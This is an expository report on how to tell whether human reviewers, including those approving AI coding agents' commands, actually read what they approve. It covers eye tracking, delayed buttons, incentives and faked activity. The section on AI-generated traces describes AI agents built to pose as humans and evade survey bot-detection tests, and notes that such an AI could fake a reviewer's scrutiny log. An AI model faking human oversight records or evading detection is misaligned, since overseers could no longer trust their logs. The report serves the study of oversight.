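Unlike clicks or time, gaze data can show which lines on screen a reviewer looked at. In Khojah and colleagues' recordings, one developer spent about two minutes on a labelled passage and later returned to another. The recordings also showed that some people checked the code against the prompt, while others read the prompt once and then moved on to the code. Gaze data may also help identify careful reviewers who read without touching the mouse.

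Collecting this data requires careful setup and extra software. Tang and colleagues calibrated the eye tracker before each of the three tasks and asked participants not to move their heads much. They also kept the doors and windows closed and the lighting constant, and enlarged the text in the editor to 20 points. Because code moves as people scroll, they needed a program inside the editor to work out which code was at each position on the screen. Yabesi and colleagues, who used a similar setup, describe their tracker as precise enough to identify a single line of 10-point text. That is enough to show that a reviewer looked at a line containing a wrong variable name, but perhaps not that they looked at the name.

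Eye tracking would be harder in a normal workplace than in these laboratories, because reviewers use several screens, change position and work in varying light. Khojah and colleagues' participants wrote their comments on a second screen, while the tracker was attached to the first. In a setup like that, a look at documentation on the second screen could appear in the data as a gap in attention.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. Khojah and colleagues did not publish their raw data or interview transcripts because these could reveal who the participants were or where they worked. An employer that tracked gaze would already know who each reviewer was, and would have a record of what they looked at throughout the working day. *GazeCopilot* feeds gaze data to an AI model as people work so that the model can adapt its answers. An organisation using such a tool might therefore collect these records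 for reasons unrelated to checking approvals.

People may also read differently when they know their eyes are being tracked. The Swiss hospital could time its doctors with hidden stopwatches and then compare their speed once they knew they were being timed. An organisation could not easily make the same comparison with an eye tracker, because each person has to sit down and calibrate it.

A short study with volunteers would avoid some of these drawbacks. They could review changes containing planted faults while software recorded their gaze and the ordinary log. If time on screen predicted the faults they caught about as well as gaze did, the organisation would have little reason to track reviewers' eyes in daily work.

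## Minimum review times and delayed buttons

A minimum review time prevents reviewers from making a decision until a set time has passed. In software, this usually means that the "Approve" button stays inactive for some seconds, sometimes with a visible countdown. Almost any organisation could add such a timer, including the many that won't use eye tracking.

Designers delay buttons for different reasons, which require very different lengths of delay. A delay meant to prevent accidental or tricked clicks only has to be longer than a person's reaction time, which is about a second at most. A delay for reading has to last as long as the text takes to read, which is 25 seconds for a 100-word warning at an average speed. A delay meant to counter impulse or pressure has to last until the impulse fades or a phone scammer loses influence over the victim, which could take hours. Android's waiting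 period for unverified apps is of this last kind.

Only the reading delay is meant to produce scrutiny. People easily mistake the others for it, as happened with the best-known delayed button.

### Firefox's install button

*Race conditions in security dialogs* (Ruderman, 2004) describes how an attacker could use a website to trick people into approving a software installation without noticing. The page asks visitors to type "only" to prove that they are human. As soon as they type the "n", the page tries to install a program, and the browser opens a dialog with "Yes" and "No" buttons. The visitors are still typing, so the final "y" presses "Yes". In another version, the attacker persuades them to double-click on a particular spot. The first click opens the dialog and the second lands on its "Yes" button.

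Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, responded by keeping the install button inactive for three seconds after the dialog appeared. The delay stops the trick whether or not the user reads the dialog, because the stray keystroke or click arrives while the button is still inactive.

Many users assumed the delay was there to make people read. In a blog version of *Race conditions in security dialogs*, Ruderman complained that some of them had set it to zero for that reason. One reader replied that the visible countdown had given that impression. Advanced users were the most vulnerable to the attack, since they type and double-click faster than they react to something unexpected.

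Mozilla contributors also disagreed about the purpose of the delay. In *Reduce security dialog delay to 1 second, and fade in install button*, a discussion that began in 2008, some defended the delay, by then two seconds, as time to read the dialog. Two seconds is enough to read about eight words. Another contributor recalled that the figure had been chosen more or less arbitrarily. Mozilla later planned to cut the delay to one second and replace the countdown with a button that faded in, but it retired the dialog before making these changes.

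By 2017, a contributor to Mozilla's *Add delay before an action can be taken on a persistent notification* had explained that the delay only had to allow for reaction time and would ideally go unnoticed. The safe choice, such as "Cancel", could work immediately. The discussion also dealt with a trick in which a website covers a permission prompt with another window and closes that window just as the user clicks. Firefox now restarts the delay when the window with the prompt becomes active again.

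According to Firefox's source code on Searchfox, a click during the delay only restarts the timer, presumably because someone who is still clicking has not reacted to the prompt. Without a limit, a user who kept clicking could never dismiss the prompt. A test on Searchfox shows that Mozilla has since capped the extra wait from repeated clicking at 20 times the delay, or ten seconds if the delay is half a second.

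Mozilla treats a missing or overly short delay as a security flaw. Its *Delay following click events in file download dialog too short* (2016) describes a delay on Apple computers so short that the second click of a double-click could open a downloaded program. Intruder, a site that tracks software vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in Firefox versions before 140, in which a page warning about an unencrypted website had no delay.

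A half-second delay before the button works leaves the log almost as informative as before. A reviewer can still approve after two seconds, and the log would still show that they did not read a 100-word warning in that time.

### Waiting, swiping and retyping

A longer delay may not make people read. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) compared several ways of drawing attention to the one important line in a security dialog.

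In their first experiment, online workers thought they were evaluating computer games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install a Microsoft program. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for about half of the 2,277 people who reached it and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the rest.

Some people saw an ordinary dialog. In other versions, a yellow highlight moved across the dialog to the publisher's name, with or without a five-second wait before the install option worked. Another version required people to move the cursor across the publisher's name before they could install the program, and another required them to retype the name. People could cancel immediately in every version.

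| Dialog | Installed the genuine program | Installed the fake | Installed the fake and could not identify its publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) |
| Highlight | 64 of 92 (70%) | 40 of 94 (43%) | 32 of 94 (34%) |
| Highlight and 5-second wait | 56 of 94 (60%) | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 of 96 (15%) |
| Swipe | 50 of 90 (56%) | 31 of 86 (36%) | 22 of 86 (26%) |
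| Retype | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |

With the ordinary dialog, people were about as likely to install the fake program as the genuine one, so the publisher's name hardly affected their decisions. The dialog with a highlight and a wait did much better, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found the improvement statistically significant.

But most of that improvement may have come from the highlight. The gap between installation rates for the genuine and fake software was 27 percentage points with the highlight alone and 28 with the wait added. The wait lowered both rates by about ten points, which suggests that it discouraged people from installing anything. It also seems to have made them more aware of the publisher, since far fewer installed the fake without being able to identify its publisher afterwards. But more installed it knowingly (16 of 96, compared with 8 of 94).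 In earlier trials, people who did this often said that their antivirus software made them feel safe.

Making people retype a name is about as close as software can get to forcing them to read it. All 31 people in that group who installed the fake had just typed its misspelled name, yet eight of them could not pick it out of a list a few minutes later. Those eight may have copied the name letter by letter without thinking about what it meant, much like the students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

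The second experiment tested a longer wait. This time, 573 people saw a dialog requesting permission for a game either to store a website cookie, which is harmless, or to access every file on the computer.

| Dialog | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 51% |
| Highlight and 5-second wait | 36% | 27% |
| Highlight and 10-second wait | 24% | 19% |
| Retype | 23% | 7% |

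Doubling the wait made people less willing to grant either permission, but no better at telling the two apart. With only about 35 people in each cell for the two waits, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, an organisation that judged a ten-second lock by the approval rate, and saw approvals fall by half, might conclude that its reviewers had become stricter when many had just given up on the request.

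A countdown may also distract users from the text. One contributor to a Mozilla discussion argued that removing the delay would improve security in some cases, because users might check whether an add-on was signed instead of watching the countdown. According to another Mozilla discussion, Google's Chrome once protected its dialogs by making them appear slowly. That guards against mistimed clicks, but hiding the text would be even worse for scrutiny than showing a countdown, because people have nothing to read while they wait.

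Whether people wait before or after seeing the proposal also matters. In a 2021 experiment on AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some people wait before the advice appeared. Others had to make their own decision first, and others saw the advice only if they asked for it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. A wait before the advice gives people time to form their own opinion, but a locked "Approve" button makes them wait when they can already see the proposal, so it might not have the same effect.

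### After many repetitions

Most people who approve things at work have seen the same dialog many times. In their third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked 878 people to answer as many pop-ups as they could in five minutes. Each pop-up showed how many the person had dismissed, and only the "Yes" button worked. After about two and a half minutes (or 22 pop-ups, in some groups), an instruction to press "No" and finish early replaced the count.

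Only about one in seven people with the ordinary pop-up followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 59% of those given the highlight and five-second wait, 58% of those who had to swipe and 73% of those who had to retype. Waiting worked as well as swiping, at least when a highlight showed people where to look and they had nothing else to do. The experiment did not test a wait without the highlight. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues warn that people who found the delays annoying had more reason to try the "No" button once it became available.

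In a follow-up in 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?*, varied the number of repetitions. They concluded that swiping and retyping resisted habituation, while some of the other designs lost effect as people got used to them. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of the experiment using the original software. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time:

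| Pop-ups seen before the change | Ordinary, 2014 | Swipe, 2014 | Ordinary, 2019 | Swipe, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, swiping still helped, but its effect wore off. With about 90 people in each group, the fall from 55% to 37% would not easily happen by chance. The median time to answer the last pop-up before the change also fell, from 32 seconds for people who had seen one pop-up to under five seconds for those who had seen 20. Some of them had probably learned to swipe without reading the words beneath.

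Busse and colleagues then tested whether people are more attentive when mistakes cost them money. They asked 1,236 people to open messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those signed "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each message they correctly accepted, up to 50 cents, and lost the whole bonus if they accepted one signed "Unknown".

The money reduced the share of wrong choices by 12 to 14 percentage points. Requiring a swipe made no significant difference to people who had started with one or three good messages, but reduced wrong choices by about 18 points among those who had started with 20. So for people used to a long run of good messages, the swipe helped roughly as much as the money. Bad messages were also rarer in the group that started with 20, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of rarity.

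These experiments give no strong reason to prefer either a plain wait or a required action the first time people see a dialog. After many repetitions, an action that involves the important text seems safer, and retyping seems safest. Retyping is also the slowest, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues would reserve it for decisions where a mistake would be particularly serious.

None of the designs tested whether a longer look helps someone judge a difficult item, because the important line was short and the right answer was fairly obvious to anyone who noticed it. With harder targets, slowing people down can fail completely, as it did for the baggage searchers who received speeding tickets.

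### What a minimum does to the log

Suppose that a reviewer would naturally approve an item after *T* seconds, and that the software locks the button for *D* seconds. If the reviewer changes nothing except to wait for the button, and needs *r* seconds to click once it works:

recorded time = the larger of *T* and *D* + *r*

Disabling a button for a time *D* shifts every decision that would have come sooner to just after *D*. With a ten-second delay, a reviewer who would have clicked after one second and one who finished reading after eight both appear in the log at slightly more than ten seconds.

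This matters because very short times were the most informative part of the log. The table shows 1,000 invented approvals before and after a ten-second lock. As in the earlier example of the opened file, half are real reviews and half are empty. The lock does not change how anyone reviews.

| Recorded time | Before: real | Before: empty | After: real | After: empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 seconds | 10 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
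| 3 to 10 seconds | 90 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 to 12 seconds | 50 | 10 | 150 | 430 |
| Over 12 seconds | 350 | 70 | 350 | 70 |

Before the lock, only 3% of approvals made in under three seconds were real (10/310), so an analyst could flag them all and catch 300 of the 500 empty approvals with few mistakes. After the lock, the most suspicious approvals are those made between 10 and 12 seconds, but flagging all of them would be wrong about one time in four, because 150 of the 580 are real. The average review time has also gone up, although the reviewers are no more careful.

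If the lock had worked perfectly, and all 430 people with empty approvals in the pile had used the ten seconds to read the item properly and clicked as soon as they could, the log would still show 580 approvals between 10 and 12 seconds and 420 after that. Full compliance with a minimum is therefore not evidence that it improved anything. Nearly every doctor met the seven-minute colonoscopy target, for example, without finding more polyps.

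A rise in times well beyond the minimum would be more encouraging, since people who had started to read might need longer than ten seconds. But it could also mean that people were doing something else. If 200 of the 430 switched to their email during the wait and came back late, their approvals would move into the group over 12 seconds. The share of real reviews would fall from 83% to 56% in that group and rise from 26% to 39% in the pile, so the recorded time would be a weak guide to whether any given approval was a real review.

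A minimum review time removes only the evidence that shorter decision times would have provided. With a ten-second minimum, an approval after 11 seconds still shows that nobody read a 600-word document in that time. To remove that evidence too, the minimum would have to be at least as long as the document takes to read.

Required actions lose their value as evidence in a similar way. When opening a file is optional, reviewers who leave it unopened are probably not reviewing it. Once the software requires reviewers to open the file before approving, the log will contain a file-open event for every approval, including those given without any real review.

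### Keeping some of the evidence

Software can keep some of the timing data that a delayed button would otherwise hide by recording clicks made before the button unlocks. The Firefox code on Searchfox records the time of the first click on a prompt's main button before it checks whether the delay has passed. A click after 0.3 seconds is therefore still recorded, even though it has no effect.

Logging early clicks works best if the button looks normal while it is inactive, because people seldom click a greyed-out button. But silently ignoring clicks confuses users. In one Mozilla discussion, someone had reported the ignored clicks as a bug, and a developer suggested showing the buttons as disabled. That would probably confuse users less, but it would also remove most of the early clicks from the log.

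Early clicks need checking before anyone treats them as human behaviour. Mozilla's *What should we do about security.notification_enable_delay?* describes measurements, begun in 2013, of how quickly users answered prompts. More than half of the first reports showed a click within 200 milliseconds, a speed the engineer running the measurement could hardly match even with the cursor already in place. Some reports came from Mozilla's own automated tests. In a later test version, about 1.5% of clicks appeared to come within 50 milliseconds, and the engineer suspected a timing fault. Because the browser might have been ignoring genuine clicks, Mozilla switched off the delay in that version while it introduced a more accurate clock.

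Rejection times can also remain informative if the software locks only the "Approve" button, as Mozilla's contributor recommended for dangerous choices. A reviewer who spots a fault after two seconds can then reject the item immediately. Locking both buttons would hide how quickly reviewers found such faults and make them wait for no benefit.

To test whether the lock improves scrutiny, an organisation could apply it to a random half of the prompts and plant the same kinds of fault in both halves. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted faults without the lock and 55 of 100 with it, and reject 2% of sound items either way, the lock has improved their judgement. If they instead reject 17% of sound items with the lock, it has probably just made them less willing to approve. The unlocked half would still provide natural decision times, although reviewers who are used to waiting might slow down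 there too.

### The price of waiting

How much time people lose to a delay depends mainly on how often they encounter it. A contributor to Mozilla's 2008 discussion pointed out that someone would have to install 30 add-ons to lose a minute to the two-second delay, but a developer working with a coding agent could see 50 prompts in a session.

Suppose that a ten-second lock adds an average of six seconds to each prompt, that one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command, and that the lock raises the share of dangerous commands that developers refuse from 14% to 24%. The 14% is close to the result of Anthropic's test with planted commands, and the other numbers are invented. For every 1,000 prompts, developers would wait an extra 100 minutes and refuse an extra 0.1 dangerous commands, so each additional refusal would require about 17 hours of waiting. That might be worthwhile to avoid losing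 a company's customer database, but not to prevent a mistake that someone could undo in a minute.

Each additional refusal requires less waiting if the software can identify riskier prompts. If it locked only 2% of the prompts and these included half of the dangerous ones, each additional refusal would take 40 minutes of waiting, assuming that the lock worked equally well on them. It might even work better, because developers would see it less often and be less likely to get used to it.

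The calculation leaves out interruptions. A reviewer who has to wait ten seconds may start on something else and return several minutes later. By then they may have forgotten what the agent was doing. A longer lock gives reviewers more time to read but also makes it more tempting to leave.

People who find a delay pointless may remove it. According to one contributor to the 2008 discussion, most Firefox users who found the hidden setting changed it to zero, which also removed their protection against being tricked into clicking. An employer can prevent this by locking the setting. Tenable's *6.12 Set Delay for Enabling Security Sensitive Dialog Boxes*, part of a security checklist, recommends a two-second delay and includes a command to lock it.

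Developers using coding agents can often avoid approval prompts by saving a rule that approves similar commands or by letting an automatic check decide. Delaying the approve button on every prompt gives them a reason to do so. The remaining human approvals might then all meet the minimum time, while more of the agent's actions run without anyone looking at them.

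## How reviewers respond when time is monitored or targeted

A reviewer can satisfy an enforced minimum review time by waiting, and can meet a speed target by reading less. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) developed a standard economic model of this problem. They wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they could pay for measured results.

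### Rewarding the part that shows

In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. For a reviewer, let *m* be the effort that goes into whatever the software measures, such as closing requests quickly, and *s* the effort that goes into scrutiny. The reviewer's pay is

pay = fixed wage + *α* × measured result

The burden on the reviewer depends only on total effort, *s* + *m*. People will work up to some level without extra pay, but each unit of effort beyond that level is a burden.

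A reviewer who moves one unit of effort from scrutiny to speed works just as hard but earns more. The reviewer therefore gains by moving all effort to speed, however small the speed bonus *α* is. If *α* is zero, the reviewer has no reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide their effort as the employer asks. The employer therefore does best to pay no speed bonus when the work is worthless without scrutiny.

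Real reviewers would probably not abandon scrutiny for a few cents, because many of them care about catching faults or fear blame for missing one. The inspection model gives a milder version of the same effect. Take the inspector who values each catch at ten hours of work, and add a bonus that doubles the value of every second saved. The best time per item then falls by a little over 40 seconds, however common the faults are:

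| Share of items with a fault | Best time, no bonus | Best time, with bonus | Faults detected, no bonus | Faults detected, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 321 seconds | 279 seconds | 69.7% | 69.3% |
| 1% | 86 seconds | 45 seconds | 53% | 37% |

The bonus barely reduces detections when half of the items are faulty, because the inspector was already spending long enough on each item that more time would have caught few extra faults. When faults are rare, as they probably are among permission prompts, the bonus reduces detections by nearly a third.

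A minimum review time tempts reviewers to do the opposite and pad their time on screen. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who manipulate the measure itself, and say an employer has to weigh the resulting waste against the genuine work the incentive produces.

They also point out that an employer can encourage a task by making the alternatives less rewarding. A locked button does this when the reviewer has nothing else to do, because reading no longer delays anything. A doctor holding a colonoscope has few other ways to spend the extra minutes, but a developer can check email, so a lock will probably be less effective at getting developers to read.

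### Faster code review at Meta

Meta (2022) reports that its engineers were less satisfied with code review the longer their slowest changes took to review. In early 2021 the median change spent only a few hours waiting for reviewers, but the slowest quarter could take as much as a day longer. The code review team set out to reduce the 75th percentile of "Time In Review", the total time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act. As a safeguard, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, which it expected to fall if they began approving changes without reading them.

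One of the team's tools, Nudgebot, sent chat reminders about neglected changes to the reviewers most likely to respond. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, says in *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* the trial began with 15 teams that had opted in. In Meta's later experiment, average Time In Review fell by 7% and the share of changes that waited more than three days fell by 12%. Meta's 2022 account gives no figures for Eyeball Time.

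*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes another change at Meta. When an engineer asks a whole team for a review, each member may leave it to the others, so software assigned the review to one person chosen at random from the three most suitable experts. Time In Review fell by 11.6%, and none of the guard measures got worse.

Both tools mainly shortened the wait, which may explain why they did no obvious damage. In the invented pull request that took 206 minutes, skipping the reading would have saved 14 minutes, while opening the request on arrival would have saved 150. When waits are that long, starting sooner is the easiest way to meet a target. Rubber-stamping becomes more tempting when the queue is so long that nobody can start sooner, and Meta may be approaching that point. According to DX, AI agents are increasing the volume of code there, the share of changes reviewed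 within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have thousands of reviews pending.

Eyeball Time would fall if reviewers began approving most changes without reading them, but it might not fall if they did this with only some changes. Suppose reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 100 changes. If they later approve 20 unread and spend 12.5 minutes on each of the other 80, perhaps because changes have become larger, the average is still ten minutes. A fall can also be harmless, since an expert may need less time than a colleague who doesn't know the code. The measure is more trustworthy while reviewers gain nothing by raising it. If managers made Eyeball Time a second target, reviewers could meet it by leaving changes open on screen.

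### Patent examiners with half the time

The US Patent Office provides much better evidence of what happens to approvals when reviewers have less time. Its examiners must grant an application unless they can state why it fails the legal requirements. The office allots them a number of hours per application, which shrinks by 10% to 15% with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allotment falls from 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 to 23.4 at GS-14.

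In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used these promotions to study 1.4 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, and separated the effect of promotion from that of experience. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

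The share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points as their time allowance fell by about half. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness. These rejections take especially long because the examiner usually has to draw on several earlier documents and explain why combining them would have been obvious. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had the GS-7 allowance.

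The last promotions also let examiners sign off on decisions without a senior colleague's review, which could make them more lenient regardless of their hours. But the earlier promotions reduced their hours without changing this supervision, so Frakes and Wasserman could attribute much of the effect to time.

The additional patents seem to have been worse than average, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less. The higher grant rate therefore probably doesn't mean that examiners with more time had been too strict. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes later work by Frakes and Wasserman that compared the patents with decisions at foreign offices and with the results of legal challenges. This work also suggests that the additional grants included more mistakes, and that hurried examiners are more likely to allow a bad patent than to refuse a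 good one. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal and application costs.

A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant, because only a refusal needs reasons. Code reviewers are in a similar position, since they can approve with one click but have to explain an objection. If they respond in the same way, a speed target will mostly make them miss problems rather than raise false alarms. Patent decisions take an average of 19 hours, so it is hard to guess from them how large the effect would be in other kinds of approval.

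### Auditors' sign-offs and timesheets

Auditors check a company's accounts by working through a list of steps and signing off each one. When the budgeted hours are too few, they can sign off a step they have not finished, or do the work and leave some of the hours off their timesheets.

*Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* surveyed 409 staff at the "Big Eight", the largest accounting firms at the time. Eighty-five per cent said they never, very rarely or rarely signed off steps prematurely, which leaves about 60 people who did so more often. The true number may be higher, since the survey asked people to admit to misconduct. The most common reasons were a belief that the step wasn't essential and a lack of time. Senior staff seemed the most likely to do it, and usually said the risk was low. They may often have been right, but the record still showed the check as done.

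A more recent survey of auditors at Britain's four largest firms, *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, treats premature sign-off and under-reported hours as two signs of the same pressure. They distort the record in different ways. Suppose an audit has a budget of 40 hours. One auditor works 30 hours, signs off the remaining steps without doing them and reports 40. Another does every step, which takes 50 hours, and also reports 40. The timesheets are identical, so they can't show which audit to trust. If the firm uses them to plan the next audit, the budget will stay too small.

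Auditors have also altered the time of sign-off. CPA Ontario (2023), the Canadian province's accounting regulator, reports that auditors at Deloitte changed their computer clocks to get around a control in the firm's audit software. Between November 2016 and May 2018, they backdated more than 930 working papers in at least 39 audits. Deloitte admitted breaching the professional code and paid C$1.59 million in fines and costs.

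According to CPAB (2021), Canada's national audit regulator, staff at Deloitte's head office had known that this was possible. They considered telling auditors not to do it, but did not, because they believed the firm could not systematically prevent or detect such changes. Review software can avoid this particular problem by taking timestamps from a server that reviewers do not control.

### Keys held down

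In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment unit. *Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees* (Pringle, 2024) quotes the bank's regulatory filing, which refers to "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". The filing does not specify how they did it, for how long, or whether they were at home. Devices that move a mouse or press keys are cheap and easy to buy.

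British police forces have published more detail. HR Grapevine's *Ex-detective caught faking work by 'key jamming' while WFH* (2025) describes a detective in Durham who spent 45 of 85 logged-in hours pretending to work. For 88 minutes one morning, the detective's laptop recorded only about 30 presses of "h" and more than 16,000 of "i", or about three presses a second. HR Magazine's *Police officer found guilty of work avoidance tactics* describes an officer in Leicestershire who held a key down with a watch and went to sleep. The officer's laptop recorded 83 times as many presses of that key as the workforce average.

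These people stood out in the logs because they produced far more activity than anyone who was really working. Someone who faked an ordinary amount would have been much harder to find, so the known cases can't show how common faking activity is.

The motive for faking keystrokes can also be more complicated than it appears from the log. Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026) describes a sergeant who weighed down the keys with a picture frame and recorded three to eight times as many keystrokes as colleagues in similar roles. The sergeant said this kept the laptop awake, making it possible to monitor calls on a separate screen. The panel still found gross misconduct. According to HR Grapevine's *Police worker 'key-jammed' laptop with nail varnish bottle* (2026), an officer in Norfolk who jammed a key with the bottle spent some of the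 time revising for an exam but also did other work.

### AI-generated traces

Software can now produce a believable record of reading, not just the activity that a weight on a keyboard produces. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI system that completes online surveys while posing as a person. One part reads each question and chooses an answer that fits an invented person's age, income and education. The other part waits for a realistic reading time based on that person's education, moves the mouse along human-like paths and types one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes. The system passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch inattentive people.

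Decision time, cursor movement and typing are the same traces an organisation might use to check its reviewers. An AI system like Westwood's could in principle open a code change, scroll through it at a believable speed and approve it. If the AI also examined the code, the approval might be fairly good, but the log would falsely show that a person had scrutinised the change.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested how easily researchers can detect AI agents that answer surveys. They gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents. The most effective test flagged answers with unusually fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes or odd patterns of pasting.

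| Who took the survey | Flagged by the typing test |
|---|---|
| People, in person | 0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents that outside experts built without seeing the tests | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person's help | 63% |
| Agent whose designer knew the tests | 0% |

The last agent also passed the other tests its designer tried to evade. Zhang and colleagues do not expect survey cheats to copy it, because it cost $6.23 to run for a survey that paid $1, and took 22.5 minutes when people took about eight. But in professional work, eight minutes of a reviewer paid $50 an hour costs nearly $7, so the agent would roughly break even, not counting the cost of building it. An employee may also have months to learn what the employer's software checks.

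The typing test would be less useful for approvals anyway, because a reviewer can ask an AI whether a change looks safe and then click "Approve" themselves, leaving no typing to test.

Researchers disagree about how often AI already completes surveys. In Zhang's study, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five best tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of those from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the danger to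 surveys. Even if they are right, a human-looking log is no harder to fake.

### Detecting padded and faked times

Padding can show up as more decisions than expected just above a time threshold. Suppose an organisation asks reviewers to spend at least 60 seconds on each request but does not enforce this minimum in the software. The invented counts below are for similar requests before and after the rule.

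| Recorded time | Approvals before | Approvals after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50 seconds | 100 | 25 |
| 50 to 60 seconds | 90 | 15 |
| 60 to 70 seconds | 80 | 230 |
| 70 to 80 seconds | 70 | 70 |

After the rule, there are 150 fewer approvals below the threshold and 150 more just above it. About two-thirds of the approvals just above the threshold (150/230) therefore come from reviewers who stretched their time to comply. A button locked until the threshold would produce the same cluster without reviewers deliberately stretching their time, so this check works only when reviewers can choose whether to comply. Even then, only planted faults could show whether the added seconds improved anyone's judgement.

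Another sign is timing that is too regular. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, looked for machine-made response times among 39 people in an online experiment. They relied on three properties of human timing:

- People's times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, while simple simulated times form a symmetrical bell curve.
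- People's times usually vary more in conditions where they are slower on average.
- A person's response time tends to resemble the one before it.

Several participants lacked at least one of these properties. Nobody confirmed that they were bots, and different participants failed different checks, so some may have been unusual people. The checks also suit a laboratory task with hundreds of similar trials better than a queue of approvals. If a reviewer receives ten short requests followed by ten long ones, consecutive decision times will be similar even if a script generates them from each request's length.

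For reviewers, testing whether the activity depends on the content may be more useful. The Durham detective's keystrokes could not have been part of any document. Someone faking activity more subtly might scroll through every file at the same speed, or spend as long on a blank page as on a difficult function. An analyst could compare a reviewer's times on easy and hard changes of equal length, as with the two invented reviewers, only one of whom took longer on hard changes. But a methodical person may also read at a steady pace, and an AI that reads the change could learn to slow down on the hard parts.

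Any of these checks will flag some honest people. Suppose ten of 500 reviewers fake their activity, and a set of checks catches all ten but wrongly flags 2.4% of the others, the rate for Zhang's in-person participants. The checks would flag about 22 reviewers, of whom about 12 would be honest. A flag is therefore a reason to look at someone's work, not proof of misconduct. Greater Manchester Police opened misconduct investigations into 26 officers, staff and contractors over abnormal keystrokes in 2025. The force said it would take decisive action where it proved deliberate behaviour, but it had already withdrawn permission to work from home during the investigation.

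Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that cheaters cannot prepare for them. An employer who follows this advice has to keep some of its monitoring secret from staff, who may reasonably want to know how the employer judges them.

### Whether monitoring improves the work

The bank and police cases show that monitoring can find people who are not working. They don't measure whether anyone's work improved, and a return to normal keystroke counts doesn't show that a police force is solving more crimes.

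Colonoscopy studies offer better evidence because researchers also counted what the doctors found. Detection rose among the Swiss doctors once they knew they were being timed, but it didn't rise at Sawhney's hospital, so monitoring can improve inspection but doesn't always.

Apart from Meta's experiments with code review, all of this evidence comes from other occupations. Researchers have measured very little about people who approve AI agents' actions. Anthropic's test with planted commands showed that repeated prompts were associated with fewer refusals, but it did not test a time target. Approving an agent's command also differs from most of the jobs studied because it usually takes seconds and the reviewer can often avoid it by saving a rule.

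An organisation could measure the effect of time rules directly by randomly assigning teams a speed target, a minimum review time or neither, and planting the same faults in the work each group reviews. It would also need to count the actions each group approves automatically.
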